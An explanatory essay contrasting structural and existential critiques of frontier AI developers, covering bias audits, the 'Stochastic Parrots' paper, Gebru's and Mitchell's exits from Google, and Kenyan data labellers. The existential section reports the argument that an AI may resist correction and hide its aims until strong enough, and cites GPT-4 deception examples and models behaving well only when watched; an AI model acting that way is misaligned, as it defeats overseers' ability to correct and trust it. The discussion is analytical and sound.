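# Structural and existential framings of the harm done by frontier AI developers

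## What the two framings say and what each asks of developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people think these companies are doing serious harm, or are about to, but they disagree about what the main harm is. Some critics are mainly concerned with biased software, badly paid workers and the growing power of a few firms. Others want above all to prevent a future in which people lose control of an AI system and humanity dies out or survives with no say over its own affairs. "Structural framing" and "existential framing" are convenient names for these two views, though plenty of people hold both.

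Researchers in this area mostly work under two other labels, AI ethics and AI safety. The structural framing is loosely associated with AI ethics, and the existential framing with AI safety. But a good deal of ethics research is mathematics about fairness, and a good deal of safety research is about making models reliable. Researchers can do either kind of work without taking a view about the main harm.

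### What a frontier developer does

To make a model, a developer collects huge amounts of text, code and images and trains a neural network on them, using thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Contract workers label data and rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model further to give the kind of answer that people rated highly. Staff then test the model. The company sells access to it, publishes it for anyone to download, or keeps it for internal use.

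Critics can find fault at almost every one of these steps. Those worried about bias ask whose writing went into the training data, who labeled it and how much they were paid, while those worried about loss of control ask whether the tests would catch a model that behaves well only when people are watching.

### The structural framing

In the structural framing, the main harms of AI development come from who owns the technology, who builds it and who has to live with it. These harms include algorithmic discrimination (automated decisions that unjustifiably treat a legally protected group worse), surveillance, poor conditions for data workers, environmental damage and the concentration of power. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of race in AI research, lists well-documented cases. Face-analysis software made more errors for some groups than for others, a health-care algorithm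 in use referred too few Black patients, and language models showed covert racism towards speakers of particular dialects.

On this view, the cause is more social than technical. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) contrast safety researchers, who often diagnose a badly specified objective, with ethics researchers, who see a system of people and machines that encodes old inequalities and spreads them. A hiring model that learns from a firm's past decisions may do exactly what its developer intended and still do harm. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe that people who think this way also tend to believe that developers could act differently, and therefore hold them responsible.

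These harms are already happening, but Bristow and colleagues dislike the label "near-term" because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. Ideally, evidence of these harms comes from audits, studies with participants and records of systems in use. But of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva examined, 68.5% used automated metrics and only about 5% reported an audit.

### The existential framing

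On the existential framing, the main harm to prevent is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, above all through loss of control: a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives the basic argument. The author is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, and his argument has three premises:

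- It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that taking over the world would require.
- People can do so in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless they make sure that its goals fit human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

Häggström argues that such a machine is possible by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence through a crude local search that is unlikely to have found the best possible mind. The premise about goals rests on two theses. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine need not be kind. The second, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping one's final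 goal unchanged. Even an AI with a harmless-sounding purpose would then have reason to resist correction, and to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them.

In this framing, the immediate cause of harm is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The underlying cause is the developers' decision to keep building before anyone has solved that problem. The harm is in the future but perhaps not far off, which is why Häggström wants to abandon the phrase "long-term". In 2020, the most ambitious estimate put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years.

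Extinction cannot be studied after it happens, so evidence for the risk has to consist of arguments, trends in capability and tests of existing models for early signs. In 2024 Häggström cited much-discussed examples of deceptive behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-4, one involving a CAPTCHA and another insider trading, which he called isolated and relatively harmless. The tests are also hard to interpret if a capable model might conceal its aims, because good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of safety than bad behaviour is of danger.

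Critics from AI ethics say that the existential case doesn't explain how the catastrophe would happen and assigns it probabilities without evidence. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that worries about loss of control assume functionality that deployed systems often lack. That objection was stronger against the systems of 2022 than it is against today's. Häggström concedes that the theory of AI goals is not a mathematical theorem, but thinks it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

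Bristow and colleagues suggest that the dispute may stem partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, since views about urgency and funding follow from that. But two people who agreed on the likelihood could still disagree about whom to protect first, and no test of a model would settle their disagreement. One might want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other might give priority to those who already carry most of the burdens.

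### Four kinds of demand

Critics of both kinds make demands about how developers govern themselves, what the law requires of them, whether they should stop, and what technical measures they must take.

| Kind of demand | Structural version | Existential version |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance | Share decisions with workers and affected communities | Give a board or outside body the power to stop a dangerous model |
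| Regulation | Liability and a right of appeal against automated decisions | Compulsory tests and incident reports for catastrophic risks |
| Pauses | Halt a harmful use, or a data centre, until affected people have a say | Halt the training of stronger models until people can control them |
| Technical requirements | Bias audits and documentation of training data | Alignment methods, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities |

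The technical demands of the two framings have largely separate literatures. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that methods that involve affected people in design are almost entirely absent from safety research. Most work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, is similarly absent from ethics research.

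Both kinds of critic could often use the same tool, such as a safety framework, and disagree only about what should trigger it. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to Silva, these documents converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, and most contain no trigger for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model that treated Black users worse in housing or hiring would not trigger any safeguard. Two exceptions are the frameworks of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review such cases, and the developer Cohere, which includes discriminatory outcomes of ordinary use. Safety frameworks can therefore cover structural harms too.

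Other demands conflict. Developers train models to avoid toxic text and build classifiers to catch it, but Silva cites papers from 2020 to 2025 which found that such measures harm speakers of African American English in particular. Deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is even harder. Publishing them reduces the power a few companies have over everyone else, but it also gives the model to people who would misuse it, and the company cannot take it back. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see in this question the central disagreement over how much centralised control of AI is justified.

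There is less disagreement about competition. The papers in their sample that engaged with both fields and discussed racing between developers largely agreed that it undermines precautions, and differed mainly over whether companies and states could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

### "Structural risk" in another sense

Writing about AI risk already used the word "structural" in a different sense. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) addressed policy analysts who sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They argued that this left out harm that arises because a technology changes people's incentives, even when everything works and nobody intends harm. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments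 into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent reading, this helped to bring on a largely defensive war.

The AI version concerns nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe if its missiles would survive a first strike. If AI makes it much easier to track submarines and mobile launchers, a government that only wants to defend itself may feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons. War could follow without any AI system firing a weapon.

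Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list monopoly, displaced workers and eroded privacy among the possible results, so their subject overlaps a good deal with the structural framing. But they attribute these harms to situations in which changing one person's behaviour would hardly change the risk. People who hold the structural framing more often want to name the company that chose the data, set the wages and took the profit. The remedy for bad incentives is coordination, so that nobody loses by being careful, whereas blaming particular owners leads to making them liable or taking away some of their power.

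One of their own examples could fit either framing. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone even though it had detected the victim in time to brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

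### How far apart the researchers are

Three studies published between December 2025 and November 2026 tried to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI safety, and all three found it to be large. But they measured different things, and each study's main figure needs some care to interpret.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Authors whose papers matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those whose papers matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and everyone else as mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

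The paper interprets this as four in five collaborations taking place between people who focus exclusively on one field. That is hard to reconcile with its own table, which classes 51% of those 4,564 authors as mixed, though this probably exaggerates the overlap because a single keyword from the other field is enough to make an author mixed. The paper also calls the contact between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the co-authorship network. Better but less dramatic evidence is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

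Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked instead whether papers in one field deal with the other field's ideas. Half of the about 3,550 papers in their corpus come from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. The other half come from an earlier review of safety research and from the output of 35 laboratories and various individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engages with the other field and integrates its concerns. The scores put 95.4% of papers in a category called "disengagement". Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

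The scores do not fully support the name of that category. The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tension, but a paper on a technical flaw in image recognition gets the same low scores without any such refusal. The study also has no comparison with other neighbouring fields, which may ignore each other just as much. The human check on the model was only partly independent, because agreement was modest at first and became substantial after the researchers had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

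The study does show how little of the quarrel takes place in research papers. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety. Another 59 seriously tried to connect the two, and many of these were about whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 dealt with the robustness of models against attack, a staple of safety research. The study did not cover blog posts or social media, where much of the arguing happens.

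Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to see whose harm safety and ethics research study. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers, and overtook ethics research in 2025, which had 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers across the six years, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers.

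Some of these results follow from the definitions. The instructions classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics papers unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem, and Silva acknowledges that the finding about race is therefore "partly true by construction". The same is true of the 11.3%, because a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk, even human extinction, did not count as mentioning harm to people. To address this, the study relies on three measures that it presents as independent of the sorting. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because the sorting had already put most papers about bias elsewhere. The other two are less affected by the sorting. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 described the harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the corpus.

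The study's findings are also uncomfortable for people on the existential side, because only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total, dealt with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the rest covered interpretability, alignment training and "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The corpus did not include preprints or company reports, so the true share of work on catastrophe is surely higher. Still, a conference paper filed under safety is usually about the behaviour of a model and states no view on extinction.

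Which field is bigger depends on how the fields are defined. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety, and found almost equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers. Silva defined safety more narrowly and, using many of the same conferences, found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the whole period.

### Objections to the two-camp picture

Bristow and colleagues describe the two stereotypes in order to criticize them. The labels are bad because concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is a matter of safety for the people it misidentifies. More importantly, people disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, whether anyone should publish powerful models, and whether a global race leaves developers any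 choice, and their answers do not fall into two neat sets. Someone can expect extremely capable AI within a few years and fear its owners more than the AI itself. Some writers have built theories on that combination, in which concentrated power is a route to permanent disempowerment.

Some people fit neither stereotype, including open-source programmers, security professionals, libertarians and the "accelerationists" who want AI to develop faster. Häggström thinks one cannot fully understand the tension between ethics and safety without considering the accelerationists. Bristow and colleagues worry that the two-camp story will become self-fulfilling as people adopt all the opinions their side is supposed to have. They sensibly recommend speaking up when one agrees with the other side, but this does not remove the disagreement about uncontrollable AI, which they regard as real.

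Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the picture of a schism for a different reason. In her July 2023 post *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, she argues that the two sides were never united. She does not call for reconciliation either. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for some of the harshest criticism of the existential side, including the suggestion that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

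She seems to be right about the history. Roytburg and Miller use the word "schism", but they describe separate origins for the two fields. They trace safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Their data start in 2020, so the data could not reveal an earlier split.

Bender has since gone further, denying in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. If that is right, the two framings may not be about the same thing. Critics who want to change what OpenAI or Anthropic does can leave that question open, since the companies, their models and their data centres exist whatever the technology is called.

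## Bias in language models: the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Google

Bender also co-wrote the best-known structural case against large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which developers train to predict text. BERT, a leading model of 2019, had 340 million parameters, while Switch-C, from early 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models were getting too big. They argued that developers were training them on more text than anyone could inspect, that this text over-represented the views of people who already had power, and that the people harmed by the environmental effects were mostly not those who benefited. By the time the paper came out in March 2021, two of its authors had lost their jobs at Google.

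### Gender Shades and the face recognition pauses

One of those two, Timnit Gebru, had already helped to show that outsiders can measure bias in a commercial product. In 2017 she and Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the two existing collections of test photographs they examined, so the researchers made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the lower three points as lighter and the upper three as darker.

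The table shows the percentage of each group that the software got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |

Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates through the "positive predictive value", a slightly different measure, but their numbers are consistent only with the ordinary meaning of "error rate". A company that published only the bottom row could have claimed that its product was ready for everyone. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for at least 61% of each program's mistakes.

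All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women even in the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones. Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women in that set. The African portraits as a whole were often of lower quality than the European ones, but this seems unlikely to fully explain the errors. The audit did not test matching a face against a database, which is what police mainly use face recognition for, so it does not measure how often such software picks out the wrong suspect.

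Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies named in the first audit had narrowed the gaps and cut their overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. Five companies are a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that public embarrassment prompted the improvement.

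In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, structural critics won a larger concession. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition, and its chief executive told Congress in a letter that the company opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020). Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year, hoping to give Congress time to act. Microsoft's president said his company had not been selling the technology to police and would not do so until there was a national law governing it (Michigan Public, 2020).

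Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition technology, came nearly three years before the best-known call for a pause on training AI. Many campaigners thought it too weak. In Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020), one demanded a halt until the dangers "can be fully addressed", while the group Fight for the Future called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt". TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* notes that Amazon has never conceded that Rekognition is racially biased. Amazon nevertheless extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021.

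In its response to that extension, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2021) blamed the technology for false arrests and the over-policing of Black and Brown communities. Better software might prevent some false arrests, but it would not reduce over-policing and could make it easier.

### From web pages to prejudice

Bender and colleagues made a similar argument about text, beginning with who writes on the internet. Young people and people in rich countries have better internet access, and developers use only parts of what they write. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys have found that between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors are women or girls.

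Harassment narrows the range of voices further. "Stochastic Parrots" cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. Some people leave for smaller sites or never join the big ones. Older people who write about age discrimination, for instance, often prefer blogs, but web crawlers are less likely to find a blog with few links to it.

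Developers then filter what they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled GPT-2's training set, so the tastes of Reddit's users also shaped the newer model. The makers of another large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This filter presumably removes a lot of pornography, but it also removes pages where gay people write about their own lives.

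Nobody had measured what else such filters removed, as the authors admitted for GPT-3. In April 2021, Dodge, Sap and colleagues measured this for C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

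More recent collections show a similar pattern. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 of them for African American English and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than the English associated with White Americans. But their work also casts some doubt on the 42% figure from Dodge and colleagues, who had used the same classifier to identify African American English. When native speakers checked documents from C4 that the classifier had labelled as African American English, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the removed documents that Dodge and colleagues counted as African American English were probably junk.

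A network that learns to predict words learns which words often occur together, including prejudiced combinations. Researchers had found, for example, that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. When people publish what a model writes, the prejudice returns to the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. If an employer uses the model to sort applications, the applicants may never learn why they were rejected.

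Bender and colleagues also worry about "value-lock". Social movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people write about events, but retraining a large model is expensive, so a model can preserve older ways of speaking.

This last step is the least certain part of the argument. Dodge and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 favoured the word "Jewish" over "Arab" when answering questions, and that C4 itself contained more positive words near "Jewish". They said they had not shown that the pattern in C4 caused the model's bias. Since 2021, developers have also put much more effort into training models after this first stage, partly to remove offensive output. A model's output today can therefore differ a good deal from what its training text would suggest.

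### The energy argument and the demands

The paper's energy figures come from a study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one translation model, together with an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Training BERT once, without such a search, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also estimated that an extra 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality cost about $150,000 in compute. The compute used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years.

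The 284-tonne estimate did not hold up well. Later in 2021, a group of Google researchers calculated that the search had emitted about 88 times less, because Google's hardware was more efficient and the search used a smaller model than Strubell and colleagues had assumed. This weakens the paper's most striking number, but it is little help in estimating total emissions once many companies train much larger models and hundreds of millions of people use them. Bender and colleagues themselves noted that running a model may use far more energy in the long run than training it.

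"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" treated the environmental harm from large language models mainly as a question of fairness. It asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, and the 800,000 people recently affected by floods in Sudan should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

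"Stochastic Parrots" addresses its demands mostly to researchers. The paper argues that before building anything, they should weigh its financial and environmental costs, ask who might be harmed, and imagine that the project has failed in order to work out why. It says they should choose what goes into a dataset instead of taking everything and trying to remove the bad parts later. They should also budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they can document. The paper asks in passing whether governments could regulate synthetic text, but it proposes no law or ban.

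The documentation rule was the most radical of these demands because it would have limited the size of models. Frontier developers have not adopted it, and outsiders usually can't examine the training data themselves. Deas and colleagues could study only open collections because the text used to train models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 is unavailable.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In November 2020 a Google vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru replied that she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and how, and that otherwise she would work out a date for leaving. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. On 2 December Kacholia wrote back that Google was accepting Gebru's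 resignation immediately, and said that the message to the list was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in a message to staff. He said the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the conference's deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also thought it ignored too much relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, that Google had not met them, and that the company respected her decision to leave. Members of her team answered that late submissions were common and that internal reviewers normally looked for confidential information, not gaps in the literature. Thousands of people, many of them Google employees, signed a letter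 of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way the episode had made some staff doubt their place at Google, but didn't say the company had fired her.

Dean's criticism does not really explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. He had a point about efficiency, as the later correction of the 284-tonne figure shows. But authors can usually fix an incomplete literature survey by revising their paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted this paper.

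Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, in breach of its code of conduct and security rules. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a security rule to document mistreatment.

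The published paper lists four authors, one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In her slides for a September 2021 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) named Mitchell as a co-author, along with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who also worked at Google.

In March 2021 a group of Google employees called on lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protection for AI researchers, and on conferences to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Researchers who wrote that a legal product was biased or wasteful were not reporting a violation, so they had little legal protection.

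Critics also concluded that some research has to happen where no developer can stop it. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with money from charitable foundations. This gave her independence, but researchers outside a company lack inside access to its models and data. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them worried mainly about losing control of AI, asked for a similar protected right to criticise their employers in public.

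### The parrot claim in 2026

The title "Stochastic Parrots" refers to the paper's claim that language models produce text without understanding what it means. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Bender and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. Instead, it is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen before, guided by how they usually combine. In their view, people find the result coherent because they are used to working out what a speaker has in mind, and they do this even when there is no speaker. They were not persuaded by high scores on tests of understanding, because other researchers had shown that models passed some of these tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

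This claim has aged worse than anything else in the paper. Models in 2026 find mathematical proofs that no human had found and write long programs that work, so their use of symbols is not haphazard. Generous reading can't explain these results, because a proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects each step without interpreting what anybody meant.

Someone who shares the paper's view of meaning could reply that a formal proof is pure form, and that a system may handle symbols very well without understanding any of them. They could also point out that developers now train models on images and on tasks with checkable answers, so many current systems go beyond the paper's definition of a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. Both replies are reasonable, but if either is right, we can no longer infer much about what a system will be unable to do from its lack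 of meaning. That removes one reason for dismissing the danger described by the existential framing, which was that a machine that can only recombine old sentences is unlikely to take over the world.

"Stochastic Parrots" makes claims about bias and cost that don't depend on whether language models understand text. A model that understood everything it read could still learn from an unrepresentative sample, and its electricity bill would be the same. More capable models do bring larger benefits to weigh against the costs, although that leaves open who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. Bias also matters more in these models, because employers will give more decisions to a system that works. The paper's four listed authors focused on these existing harms in their reply to the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

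### Bias in current models

Recent studies of hiring find bias, but its direction depends on the model and the task. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

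GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names, by 2.12 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women.

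Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove the old bias overshot and then became more precise, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or sex. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024, and they tested only smaller or older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not the strongest. Those models are worth testing, though, because employers with thousands of applications to sort may well choose cheap ones. A bias in favour of Black applicants or women is still unequal treatment, which discrimination statutes forbid.

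*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found the more traditional pattern, favoring men, in salary estimates. The researchers took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made male and female versions of each for six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, all fairly old or small, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

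Part of the gap came from the wording. The researchers had described the men with adjectives such as "decisive" and the women with adjectives such as "empathetic", because real applications and references often differ in this way. They then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same description. For the ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models tested, but for the senior expert, in only one. Where the effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. A company that checked only whom its software invites to interview could miss a difference in the software's salary estimates for men and women.

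The evidence on dialect is closest to what the 2021 paper predicted. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models continue a text. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Overall, all six leaned towards standard English, even when the user had written in African American English. Bias also appears in how models rate writers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression, using 2,019 pairs that expressed the same thing in the two dialects. The models rated African American English less favourably, and the gap widened when they saw both tweets together, as they would when ranking applicants.

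One explanation is that developers have trained models to treat names equally and have paid less attention to dialect. Bender and colleagues had warned that an audit can only find bias against groups that its designers think to check. But inattention to dialect cannot fully explain the gap, because it grew again when Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in. The researchers also retrained models to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared the two.

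## Labour: data workers in Kenya and jobs lost to AI

People have to read a great deal of violent and sexual text before a developer can train a model to avoid it. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending such text to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in Time magazine, describes the project using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. In the structural framing, what happened to these workers is one of the harms of ChatGPT, even if the chatbot never harms a user. The framing also covers people who lose a job, or never get one, because an employer uses AI instead.

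### The Sama contracts

Workers at Sama marked passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used their labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. With enough labelled examples, a classifier can sort passages nobody has read. OpenAI built this one into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them, and also used the workers' labelling to help remove toxic text from training data. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to go through that data by hand.

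OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and around three dozen people worked on them. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The workers and the company disagreed about several other conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
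|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to about $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only join group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. Perrigo had seen payslips, so the lower figures are more convincing for the junior labellers, who were most of the workers.

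Sama also defended its pay by Kenyan standards, saying that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double the minimum wage, according to the news site Condia. But Kenya has no single minimum wage. The minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, while a junior labeller on the OpenAI project took home $1.32 to $1.44. The labeller's figure is after tax and the receptionist's presumably isn't, so the real gap was smaller. However, the labeller's job involved reading about child abuse, which a receptionist's does not.

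All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Former labellers later said they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and insomnia. Their accounts can't show how common these illnesses were among the three dozen workers. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

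In February 2022 Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule, after it had started collecting images for the company as well. A billing document classed some of the first 1,400 images as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, while Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. Four employees said managers had given them a different reason for the cancellation, a Time article about Sama's work for Facebook.

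The cancellation spared the labellers further trauma but cost them money. Most moved to other work that did not pay the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One worker said they had told the company that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Labour critics mostly ask for better pay and care because ending the work would leave the workers poorer.

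### Petition, unions and lawsuits

In July 2023 four former labellers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama. They said their temporary contracts had not properly described the job. They also wanted a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, The Standard reported in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, OpenAI acknowledged that the work was challenging and said it had its own wellness standards for labellers, but did not answer the specific claims about illness.

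Two months earlier, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI had formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first union of content moderators. Data labellers have since founded their own association.

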